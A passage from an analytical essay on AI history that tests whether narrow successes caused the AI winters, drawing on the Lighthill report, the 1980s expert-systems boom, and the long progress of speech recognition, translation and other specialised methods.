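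None of the replies is evidence that general methods were working well. Sutherland warned that funding only automation would be a disaster, because he believed most of the new ideas came from basic research. But he also wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum at once, say £1 million, would not be worthwhile. McCarthy judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences. He also wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would be more guarded about their hopes, because such schemes had led people to publish predictions that turned out wrong.

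### The Edinburgh laboratory

There is another reason to be careful about attributing the British cuts to Lighthill's scientific argument. Haigh writes that the SRC commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing funding from Michie's laboratory. If so, the SRC had decided to withdraw the funding before Lighthill made his argument.

The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's and Michie's papers and puts the point more cautiously in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020). He finds that the SRC gave an apparently independent report a "preliminary steer". *Brain boxes* (Royal Society, 2025) also mentions concerns about cost at the SRC. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer, the PDP-10, so they could run the programs American laboratories were writing.

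Local quarrels mattered as well. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found that the AI researchers had made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads because they attracted publicity and had light teaching duties. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill blamed difficulties at Edinburgh for the departure of two senior colleagues, and said his report had helped AI there to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He had an obvious interest in believing this, but the remark suggests that he saw the outcome partly as the solution to a problem with Michie.

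Agar himself gives more weight to Lighthill's beliefs about science. Throughout his career, Lighthill held that the best research stays close to practical problems. According to an obituary Agar cites, Lighthill held back a major paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. A reviewer with this outlook would probably have disliked research on toy worlds even if it had been going somewhat better.

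British funding afterwards is less well documented than the usual histories suggest. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Michie recalled a "shotgun divorce" between the part of AI concerned with the mind and the part concerned with engineering, followed by a British "AI winter". According to a later introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the British academic establishment, including the SRC, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to launch another major programme until 1982. These accounts make a serious British decline likely, but they give no annual spending figures, so we can't tell from them whether funding fell by at least half. Britain was also a small part of the field, and Michie put the American effort at twenty or more times the British one.

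### The American restrictions on defence research

Haigh thinks it is unclear how, or even whether, Lighthill's attack on one controversial British laboratory started a wider collapse. Many histories say it did, because American funders read his report and began asking harder questions. American research funding was changing at the same time for a different reason.

During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct connection to military needs. Haigh gives 1973 as the date of the law that bound ARPA, but Congress had passed the first such restriction, the Mansfield Amendment, in 1969, nearly two years before Flowers wrote to Lighthill. ARPA became DARPA, adding "Defense" to its name, and the civilian National Science Foundation took on more of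 the responsibility for basic research.

This was a large change for the leading AI laboratories. ARPA had funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review or asking for specific results. DARPA wanted a clearer military justification and attached more conditions. But the restrictions applied to defence-funded research in general, so a physicist or mathematician could lose a grant for the same reason. AI researchers would have had to explain what their work did for the armed forces even if AI had never disappointed anybody.

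A defender of the argument might say that narrow results made the research harder to justify, since a machine with general ability would have had plenty of military uses. That is probably true, but it makes narrowness only one contributing cause, because a program that did one militarily useful thing very well would also have satisfied Congress.

### Did AI shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh goes further and denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500.

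Those figures imply growth of roughly 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it. The ACM grew by less than 50% over the nine years from 1969, so AI's share of computer scientists was rising. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. In 1979 AI researchers founded the AAAI, which later hosted the "Dark Ages" panel.

Haigh suggests that people came to remember a winter because the loss of easy money fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. People teaching new AI courses at less famous universities had no handshake contracts to lose.

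Membership is weak evidence of funding, however, because joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. The SIGART Bulletin also counted among the field's members a "diffuse set" of people from other areas who merely thought AI might be relevant to them. Haigh's second source, a count of how often "artificial intelligence" appears in English-language books, is weaker still, because a book attacking AI raises the count as much as a book praising it. He offers both as a first step and gives no figures for total spending on AI. The membership of an American-based society also reveals little about Britain, so Haigh and Michie could both be right.

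Suppose total American spending on AI had stayed level in dollars from 1973 to 1978. Consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time, so its real value would have fallen by about a third. Shared among nearly three times as many SIGART members, it would have been worth about three quarters less per head. Many researchers would have been very short of money, even though the fall in total funding would have been well under the half that counts here as a funding collapse. To find out what happened, someone would need to add up AI spending by ARPA, the National Science Foundation and the other funders year by year. Figures for ARPA alone would exaggerate the fall if part of its work had moved to another agency.

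Haigh's evidence is stronger on the other half of the definition. An AI winter also requires a loss of interest in AI research, but membership of the field's main society almost tripled in five years. Unless nearly all the new members were casual onlookers, the 1970s do not qualify as a winter across the field, whatever happened to budgets.

### Narrow results and vast promises

The best evidence that narrowness did some harm comes from how researchers presented their work. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Haigh, 2023), a talk on the history of AI as a brand, describes how the name let researchers justify even a small project as a step towards fulfilling this much larger promise. Using that argument to apply for grants commits the first-step fallacy.

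Haigh draws on Agar's study to explain why this was risky. Researchers blurred the line between particular programming techniques and general intelligence, which made modest results look important. But a critic can then threaten a project by casting doubt on that connection, without finding anything wrong with the program. Lighthill did this to category B. He greatly admired Terry Winograd's program for conversing about blocks on a table, but denied that it brought machines much closer to conversing about anything else, because a wider subject would need far more knowledge and the combinatorial explosion would return.

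Agar thinks Lighthill must have got his scheme from Michie, directly or indirectly, because it closely resembles a drawing Agar found of Michie's. In a mid-1960s report on British computing, Michie had drawn AI as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the study of the brain at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them.

Researchers who depended on a few government sponsors had good reason to oversell their work. Haigh notes that early AI produced little that companies wanted to buy, so to thrive the field had to persuade rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. This gives premise 3 some support, but it is better evidence of what researchers promised than of what officials believed. ARPA asked for so little in return that it is hard to tell what it expected, and Haigh is inclined to see the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part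 of Cold War spending to their own interests.

### Which premises does the period support?

Premise 1, that AI's successes are narrow, is well supported. Lighthill and his critics disagreed about almost everything else, but none of them could name a program that was good at many kinds of task. Premise 2 is partly supported. Blind search reached a limit and machine translation stalled, but specialised programs such as DENDRAL were still improving because their designers kept adding knowledge.

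Premise 4, that disappointment drives money out of the whole field, has the least support. After 1966, machine translation lost funding while ARPA's AI laboratories prospered. In Britain, critics attacked general-purpose research and spared specialised work. The clearest cause of the funding trouble in America was a law about the military. A case of disappointed customers abandoning AI as a whole would have to come from the 1980s, when companies were buying it.

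## Why did the expert-systems boom of the 1980s end?

Many companies bought AI in the 1980s, mostly expert systems, and later gave it up. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The systems were narrow by design, each covering one specialist's job or part of it, and within a decade many of the companies that sold them had failed or changed business. No other episode fits the argument from narrow success as well. But judging whether narrowness drove the customers away requires looking at how the systems worked and what they cost to maintain.

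### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system keeps the facts of the current case in a working memory and its if-then rules in a separate store. A program called the inference engine compares the two, picks a rule whose conditions all hold, and carries out the rule's action, which usually changes the facts. It repeats this until no rule applies.

Suppose a company wants to turn customers' orders into computers that work. Its programmers might begin with four rules:

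1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and the main cabinet is full, add a second cabinet and put the controller in it.
3. If there are two cabinets and no cable between them, add a three-metre cable.
4. If there are two cabinets and no cable between them, and the floor plan puts them more than three metres apart, add a ten-metre cable.

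A customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose main cabinet is full. The office has room for a second cabinet only at the other end, five metres away. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller has no slot, so rule 2 applies and the engine adds a cabinet. Rules 3 and 4 then both apply. The engine chooses rule 4, because it includes all of rule 3's conditions and one more, and adds the ten-metre cable. Nobody wrote a rule that customers who buy disk drives may need long cables, but the program reached that conclusion in three steps.

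The engine contains nothing about disks or cables. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how Stanford researchers extracted the reasoning engine from MYCIN, the medical program, so that other people could load it with rules about other subjects. Startups sold such empty engines as "shells". To fill one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever an answer was wrong.

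### XCON

The most famous expert system did much the same job as the four rules above. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose among hundreds of components for its VAX computers, so most orders were unique and somebody had to check whether the parts in each would fit together. Digital had tried and failed to automate this with ordinary programs. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built a rule-based program that could do it. They called it R1, and it later became known as XCON.

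The real rules were longer than the ones above. McDermott prints one with eight conditions that only makes the program start checking for panel space for one kind of circuit board. His first version, from April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken about 500, twice as many as the basic task.

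Digital then gave the program 50 recent orders, and six experts who checked the results found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The company began using it in January 1980. But between May and December, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five types. Three were faults in the program's rules or data, and the other two were mistakes in entering the order and misunderstandings by the person reporting. This implies that the program made a real error in roughly 24% of orders. McDermott attributed the problems to the program having been given only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

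XCon improved a great deal. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Digital's engineers achieved this by correcting and adding rules, without any advance towards general ability. This counts against premise 2, that narrow progress stalls without general advances.

XCON was also the main evidence that expert systems paid. Digital said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and nearly every textbook repeated the claim. Middlesex puts the figure at $25 million. Haigh puts the program's initial release at 480 rules, and McDermott reports about 500 after his team rewrote it in 1980. New requirements had brought the total to about 850 by the end of that year.

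### Why upkeep became expensive

By 1987 XCON, the program Digital used to configure its computers, had about 6,200 rules. Roughly half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day, because the program had to be updated for Digital's new products.

A small change can be hard to make. Suppose the company in the earlier example starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 will add an unnecessary controller, rule 2 will add a cabinet to hold it, and rule 4 will add a cable to connect the cabinet. When the factory reports a puzzling ten-metre cable, somebody has to trace the problem from rule 4, which is correct, back to rule 1. If a programmer in a hurry instead writes a fifth rule that removes unnecessary controllers, rule 1 may put the controller back, and the program can keep adding and removing it for ever.

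A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere with each other, so 850 rules make about 361,000 pairs and 6,200 make about 19 million. Most of these pairs never interacted in practice, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, and a rule about cables couldn't interfere with one that was active only at another stage. The work of checking for interference therefore grew more slowly than the number of pairs, but the person making a change still had to know which rules it might affect.

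McDermott's evidence on whether rule-based programs are easy to extend is mixed. In 1980 he added two large new abilities to his program with almost no change to the existing rules, as supporters of rule-based programming said one could. But he also found that adding knowledge bit by bit had left the program with redundant rules and roundabout ways of doing easy things. Rewriting it took about four person-months, and he expected to have to do so again.

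Other systems had similar trouble. *Advanced Information Systems* describes how hard it was to find the rules behind a mistake in MYCIN, and how researchers built a second expert system to help find them. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) blamed the limited use of legal expert systems on governments amending and repealing laws at unpredictable times.

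By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Suppose each cost $100,000 a year, including overheads. The total of $5.9 million would be less than a sixth of the savings that Digital claimed, and less than a quarter of the lower estimate. But a smaller company that hoped to save $1 million a year and needed just six such people would spend 60% of those savings on them, before paying for software or machines. It would also have to recruit them during a shortage of AI specialists that, Haigh notes, had driven up wages.

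### Which systems survived?

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up the first wave of commercial systems. He took a catalogue of applications compiled in 1987, located an important subset of them by telephone, and recorded in detail what had happened to each by 1992. About a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. A one-third survival rate over five years implies that, on average, about a fifth of the remaining systems dropped out each year.

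In Gill's study, the most important reasons for the short lives of many of these systems seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company had trouble moving from building it to maintaining it, or priorities changed. Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic objectives did not explain these short lives.

Gill's results are probably the best evidence against the view that customers left because the programs were too narrow. But a critic could say that some of the managerial causes were really technical. If a system stops being useful when its developer leaves, nobody else can easily understand it, and a program that could learn about new products by reading the manuals would depend less on that person. Narrowness would then have contributed by making the programs expensive to maintain, even though they did what their owners had asked for.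 The results also lack a comparison with ordinary business software of the same age, and companies must have abandoned some of that software for much the same reasons.

Companies did not stop using expert systems altogether. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. People tend to write up their successes and seldom report switching a system off, so this count is better evidence of how widely the technology worked than of how long it lasted.

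### The size of the collapse

Attendance at the AAAI conference is the clearest measure of lost interest. It fell 74%, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies. Menzies's *21st-Century AI* (2003) shows that attendance was stable from 1995 but far below the peak.

Some of those who left had come for the trade show. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert-systems boom had increased attendance and brought the association a substantial income. Several research areas had also started their own conferences. The number of active researchers therefore probably fell by much less than 74%.

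The market was disappointing mainly by comparison with the forecasts. Gill reports that a market predicted to reach $4 billion was an order of magnitude smaller, or roughly $400 million. That could have supported a modest industry, but not the one investors had funded. If 20 vendors had each hired for an equal share of $4 billion, each would have planned to sell $200 million worth of products and services and sold $20 million worth.

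The companies that did worst were those that made Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language in which researchers wrote most AI programs. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues describe how 21 founders, most of them from MIT's AI laboratory, set up Symbolics in 1980, while their colleague Richard Greenblatt founded a rival, Lisp Machines Inc. Then Sun and Apollo began selling general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, using processors that other companies kept improving.

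A specialised machine loses its advantage quickly in such a market. Suppose it runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and ordinary workstations double in speed every 18 months. They catch up in about three and a half years, so the small company has to design a new processor at least that often to stay ahead. The blog Lemonodor (2007) quotes Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, who admitted that the company had been slow to see this and kept believing its own "dogma". In *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991), a Symbolics engineer acknowledged that many competitors had failed but thought that rumours of the Lisp machine's death were "greatly exaggerated". Symbolics sought bankruptcy protection in 1993, and its assets sold for about $535,000 in 1995.

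The programmer and investor Paul Graham, whom Lemonodor also quotes, agreed that Symbolics failed in a general defeat of custom hardware, which included the makers of parallel computers. If companies outside the expert-systems business failed in the same way, disappointment with AI can't be the whole explanation. Even customers who were happy with expert systems would have had a good reason to buy a Sun workstation instead of a Symbolics machine.

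### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were nearly ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. One of the test cases was a self-driving land vehicle, which DARPA abandoned at the end of 1987.

Haigh adds that other projects also disappointed, though speech recognition went well, and that Reagan-era budget cuts contributed to the retreat. DARPA then redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical computing. AI suffered the kind of loss that Drew McDermott had imagined in 1984, but DARPA would have been satisfied with a vehicle that could drive, even if it had no general ability.

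The vehicle research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon continued to improve. In 1995, Menzies reports, a vision system there steered a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the brake and accelerator. DARPA claimed that AI programs for planning logistics had saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than anyone had ever invested in AI research. Two years later, attendance at the AAAI conference was nevertheless far below its peak. Useful results evidently protect a field less reliably than John McDermott had hoped in 1984.

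Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992, according to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, and aimed to build computers for processing knowledge, using logic programming and special parallel hardware. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had pioneered expert systems, persuaded many Americans that the project was a major economic threat, which helped to release American public money. The threat never materialised, but the Japanese government kept funding the project while the American market was collapsing. In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

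The evidence for a loss of interest in the United States is strong, and vendors suffered severe losses. Real funding for the whole field probably fell by half, but this is not established, because none of these sources adds up total AI funding year by year. Huxiu calls this period the only real winter in AI's history, the one time when money and people left together. People in the field were less certain at the time. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls "continuing concern" about a winter in 1993–95, which suggests that not everyone agreed one had already arrived.

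### Which explanation fits best?

McCarthy had described expert systems in 1983 as brittle and lacking common sense, and Senator adds that they could not learn and handled uncertainty badly. But they had these weaknesses throughout the boom, when companies were eager to buy them. Buyers may have needed a few years to discover how brittle the systems were. Brittleness can explain why the market was smaller than people expected, but not why companies dropped systems that met their technical targets.

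Senator's other point about narrowness is more persuasive. A program may do its task well and still be of little use because the task is a small part of somebody's job. If diagnosis takes 10% of a doctor's time, a program that reduced this to zero would let the doctor see at most 11% more patients. XCON avoided this problem because checking orders was a bottleneck for a whole company, and removing it shortened delivery times by months. Few companies had a similar bottleneck that a few hundred rules could clear.

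Upkeep costs and staff shortages fit Gill's findings best. They also explain why Digital carried on while others gave up, and why the shells sold badly. Most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting the knowledge, so a company that bought an empty shell still faced nearly all of the expense. Cheaper workstations explain what happened to the Lisp-machine makers, and military disappointments and budget cuts explain much of what happened at DARPA. Inflated promises made each of these failures worse because companies and agencies had hired and built for something much larger.

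Some of the contagion that premise 4 predicts did occur in the 1980s. For example, a company that closed its AI group stopped buying both shells and Lisp machines. But several funders had separate reasons to withdraw at about the same time. DARPA would probably have cancelled its autonomous vehicle project even if banks and factories had been happy with their expert systems.

James Hendler, writing in 2008, put more of the blame on the researchers. *NLP Meets the World* summarises his account as a combination of three conditions. First, governments had cut American AI funding in the 1970s, but the effect was delayed by five to ten years while approved projects ran to completion. Second, researchers disowned expert systems even though the systems had succeeded in industry. Third, AI hardware became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power in research.

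The delayed effects of the 1974 cuts are hard to accept as a main cause because they would have been worst between 1979 and 1984, when funding was plentiful. Strategic Computing added a large amount more in 1983. The second condition has better support. Harmon (2017), in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?*, agrees that most AI researchers had stopped focusing on rules by the end of the 1980s, though he says they were looking for methods with a better chance of learning and more flexible ways to store knowledge. That search was sensible, but the shift away from rules left the field without its best commercial example.

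The technology often survived under another name. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, IntelliCorp, one of the main shell vendors, moved into object-oriented programming, which suited its product better. Company spending on rules inside a database no longer counted as AI spending, so some of the apparent collapse was a change of label.

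### The comparison with databases

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became commercial products at about the same time. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in companies and universities built impressive prototypes of both, won Turing Awards for them, and helped found startups. But Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful businesses, while the market for expert-system software proved unsustainable.

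If narrow products lose their funding unless they become more general, relational databases should have had a winter too. They can't diagnose an infection or hold a conversation, and nobody expected them to. Haigh's explanation for the end of the expert-systems boom is that most companies struggled to build the skills they needed to use the systems effectively. They had bought the software to automate expertise, but had to hire new experts to maintain it.

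A defender of the argument can object that databases are general in one important way. The same program can store a hospital's appointments or a factory's spare parts, and the customer only has to set up the tables. An expert-system shell could also be used for any subject, but somebody had to extract and maintain hundreds of rules for each one. This difference probably explains much of the contrast. But being easy to apply to a new subject is a much more modest requirement than general ability, and databases met it decades before anyone had a general-purpose model.

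### Cyc and the attempt to supply generality

Doug Lenat started Cyc to overcome the narrowness of expert systems by giving a computer the everyday knowledge they lacked. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he thought, the program would know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

Cyc's funding came from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of companies that the American government backed in response to Japan. Haigh says Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from 1983 onwards, but these figures look more like totals for the whole consortium than for Cyc alone. As MCC began to fall apart in 1994, the project moved to a private company, and it has since grown to about 30 million rules.

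Lenat's grand vision did not come about. One reason, according to Haigh, is that a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to develop. A table, for example, is a solid object to a furniture remover but mostly empty space to a physicist, and a program that accepts both statements without knowing when each applies can draw absurd conclusions. Expert systems mostly avoided such conflicts by staying within one subject, but Cyc had to deal with them everywhere. The attempt to escape narrowness therefore brought back the problem of upkeep on a much larger scale.

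Lenat never had a general system to sell, so Cyc's failure does not refute the claim that generality would have saved the boom. A program that could read the manuals and update its own rules might have removed most of the upkeep that customers found expensive. But nobody in the 1980s knew how to build one, and a vendor who needed sales within a year could not wait for 2,000 person-years of work. Cheaper maintenance and better connections to customers' databases were also worth having, and engineers already knew how to work on those.

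## Can specialised methods keep improving without general advances?

Speech recognition has improved for more than fifty years, and for most of that time the programs came nowhere near understanding what people were saying. It is the best example against premise 2, that narrow progress stalls without general advances, partly because a well-informed critic had predicted in print that it would stall.

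### Pierce's prediction

The critic was John R. Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had chaired ALPAC. In 1969 he published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He thought people recognise speech less by hearing each sound than by guessing what someone has probably said. In a Japanese retrospective of the same title, 古井 (2015) recounts his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot.

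Pierce concluded that a machine that could type out whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. This is Bar-Hillel's argument about translation applied to speech. Pierce doubted that more limited voice control could pay for itself, but he didn't rule it out. The programs of the day got about 95% of words right with small vocabularies and few speakers, and he saw no economic use for that. He also compared most of the researchers to "mad inventors" and accused them of raising money through glamour and deceit.

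Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition. Furui recalls that it started again a few years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

### DARPA's programme of 1971 to 1976

Lawrence Roberts, who ran computing research at DARPA, was more hopeful. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed 1,000 words instead, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

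In September 1976, Harpy, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon, met the target of misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy got 3% of words wrong and misunderstood 5% of sentences on a document-retrieval task with a 1,011-word vocabulary. He called the target one of the few five-year predictions in AI that had come true on time and within budget.

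Harpy's designers compiled every permitted sentence, with its pronunciations, into a single network in advance. To recognise a sentence, the program searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound. At each step it kept only the best path and a few that matched nearly as well, so the number of paths stayed manageable. Harpy did not need a native speaker's knowledge because its users were limited to sentences already in the network.

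DARPA ended the programme anyway. It told Congress in its statement for the 1978 fiscal year that the best system had understood more than 90% of sentences, and that the research was therefore complete. But according to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some of DARPA's own managers believed the programme had failed.

Those details could greatly change the result. With the same vocabulary, Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other system, got about 16% of sentences wrong when speakers used a simple grammar and about 42% when they used a more complex one. DARPA's director was also pressing for research that the armed services could soon use, but the best system took about a minute to process three seconds of speech.

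So meeting a narrow target did not protect the programme's funding, but a lack of general ability does not seem to be why the programme ended either. The same statement to Congress lists an X-ray laser project that DARPA closed despite great technical success, because any military benefit was indirect and distant.

### Counting instead of understanding

IBM kept working on speech. In 1975 it hired James and Janet Baker, who had built Dragon, the source of several ideas in Harpy. The Bakers relied on probabilities, such as how often one word follows another, while most speech researchers were trying to give their programs rules of English and facts about the speaker and the subject.

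A program of this kind looks for the words W that are most probable given the sound A. By a standard rule of probability, these are the words that maximise

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is how likely those words are to produce that sound, and the second is how common the words are. Suppose a sound fits "wreck a nice beach" three times as well as it fits "recognise speech", but "recognise speech" is fifty times as common in the text the program has counted. The program then scores "recognise speech" about 17 times as high (50 to 3).

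Pierce was right that listeners guess from context, but he wrongly thought that guessing well required a speaker's intelligence, when a large table of word counts could do much of it.

Word counts can miss links between distant words. In "the keys that my brother left on the table are missing", the word "are" has to agree with "keys", but a program that looks back only two words finds "the table". Church, who helped to lead the revival of statistical methods, accepts this criticism in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011). But he says attempts to capture unusual long-distance links tended to break more cases than they fixed, so engineers did better by working on the common short-range ones.

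The other obstacle was speed. At IBM the Bakers' program needed roughly an hour to decode one sentence. If the sentence lasted five seconds, the program was 720 times too slow, and computers that double in speed every 18 months would take about 14 years to close the gap. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 it launched a program for ordinary personal computers that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Faster computers, more data and better statistics made this possible, but none of them gave the program any ability outside speech.

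### The common task method

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. The revival is associated with Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, and with what Liberman (2016) calls a "common task" in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*. In a common task, the organisers choose a numerical measure of success and give everyone the same training data, and researchers compete openly for the best score.

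DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards ran the evaluations every year, under rules that managers and researchers had agreed on beforehand. Everyone could see which methods worked, so the best ones spread quickly to other teams and into products.

In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) argues that the emphasis on evaluation answered Pierce because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. A sponsor who had stopped believing researchers' promises could look at the error rate instead.

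This is also evidence against premise 3, that funders paid in expectation of general ability. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne justified the spending by the Defense Department's need for components it could build into many applications. He offered limited prototypes and objective measurements of them. In 2011 Church reported about 15 years of fairly steady results and funding, at least compared with the AI winters.

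Critics complained that the yearly tests narrowed the range of ideas. A team that would be embarrassed by a bad score next year has little reason to try a method that might take five years to work. Church expected the easy gains to run out, and warned that the next generation would have to deal with the facts about language that his own generation had been able to ignore.

### What happened to the error rate?

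The usual measure is the word error rate. To calculate it, one compares the program's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the program replaced, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript.

Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the red box to the Leeds office today", and the program writes "please send a red box to Leeds office to day". It has made two substitutions ("a" for "the" and "to" for "today"), one deletion (the second "the") and one insertion ("day"). The word error rate is therefore 4/10, or 40%, even though the box would still reach the right office.

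The table gives some results over time. The first two are Reddy's, and IBM and Microsoft published the next three for their own systems. The last comes from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which had compared 86 systems by March 2026.

| Year | System | Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hearsay-I | several small, restricted tasks | 45% |
| 1976 | Harpy | 1,011 words, restricted grammar | 3% |
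| 1995 | IBM | telephone conversations | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | telephone conversations | 15.2% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | telephone conversations | 5.9% |
| 2026 | Cohere Labs Transcribe | average of eight English collections | 5.42% |

The jump from 3% to 43% came from a change in the test. Whenever programs became good at one kind of speech, researchers moved on to a harder one, in this case strangers chatting on the telephone about whatever they liked. In 2016, Microsoft's system roughly matched the professional transcribers it was compared with on the same calls.

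Speech recognition error rates are still falling. In September 2026 the Chinese company StepFun released a speech-to-text model with a word error rate of 1.7% on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). The company's previous model had scored 4.7%.

Word error rate, however, treats all words as equally important, so it can hide errors that matter. If the program had written "Leigh" for "Leeds" and got everything else right, its error rate would have been only 10%, but the box would have gone to the wrong town. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two systems on recordings full of details such as file paths and phone numbers. Both had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87% of the important details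 and the other 79%.

### Translation after 1966

Translation recovered more slowly, and its first major success was very narrow. In 1977 the Canadian weather service began using METEO, a program from the University of Montreal that translated weather bulletins from English into French. Bulletins have a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence, and "front" in a bulletin never means the front of a house, so the ambiguity Bar-Hillel had illustrated with "pen" rarely arose. METEO passed the sentences it could not analyse to human translators. The weather service used METEO and its successors until 2001 to translate tens of thousands of words a day.

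The same researchers then tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals. The translations were fairly good, but producing and correcting them cost more than human translation, and the project lost its funding in 1981. Someone who accepts the winter argument would expect this pattern. METEO worked because weather bulletins were unusually easy to translate, and the next task needed a great deal of new work.

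Translation then improved through methods from speech recognition. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM applied the same statistical methods to the records of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. A program could learn which words tended to correspond, so nobody had to write rules for each new subject. Google offered statistical translation to the public from 2006. In 2016 it switched to neural networks that, like the earlier systems, only translated text. By Google's own tests, they made about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs.

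### Chess, proteins and weather

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips. Chess programs kept improving afterwards. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while Stockfish, a free program that runs on a laptop, is rated above 3,600 on the lists that compare programs, though the two scales don't match exactly. When general-purpose language models played each other in a public tournament in August 2025, even the better ones made elementary blunders.

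AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Its main test was a competition much like Wayne's, in which entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The 2020 version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with a laboratory measurement. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and by late 2025 it reported over three million users. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured in the preceding decades, and few sciences have a comparable collection.

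Weather forecasting shows how long specialised progress can last. Since the 1980s, forecasts based on the physics of the atmosphere have been able to usefully predict about one day further ahead each decade. Programs that learn from past weather then overtook them on many measures. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physical model on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. The European forecasting centre put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025, reporting that it was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The American weather service introduced a learned model in December 2025.

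Both services also kept their physical models running. The learned models still depended on physical models, which had helped to reconstruct the decades of weather maps they trained on. In this case one specialised method built on another, and neither could do anything except forecast the weather.

### Three meanings of "real progress"

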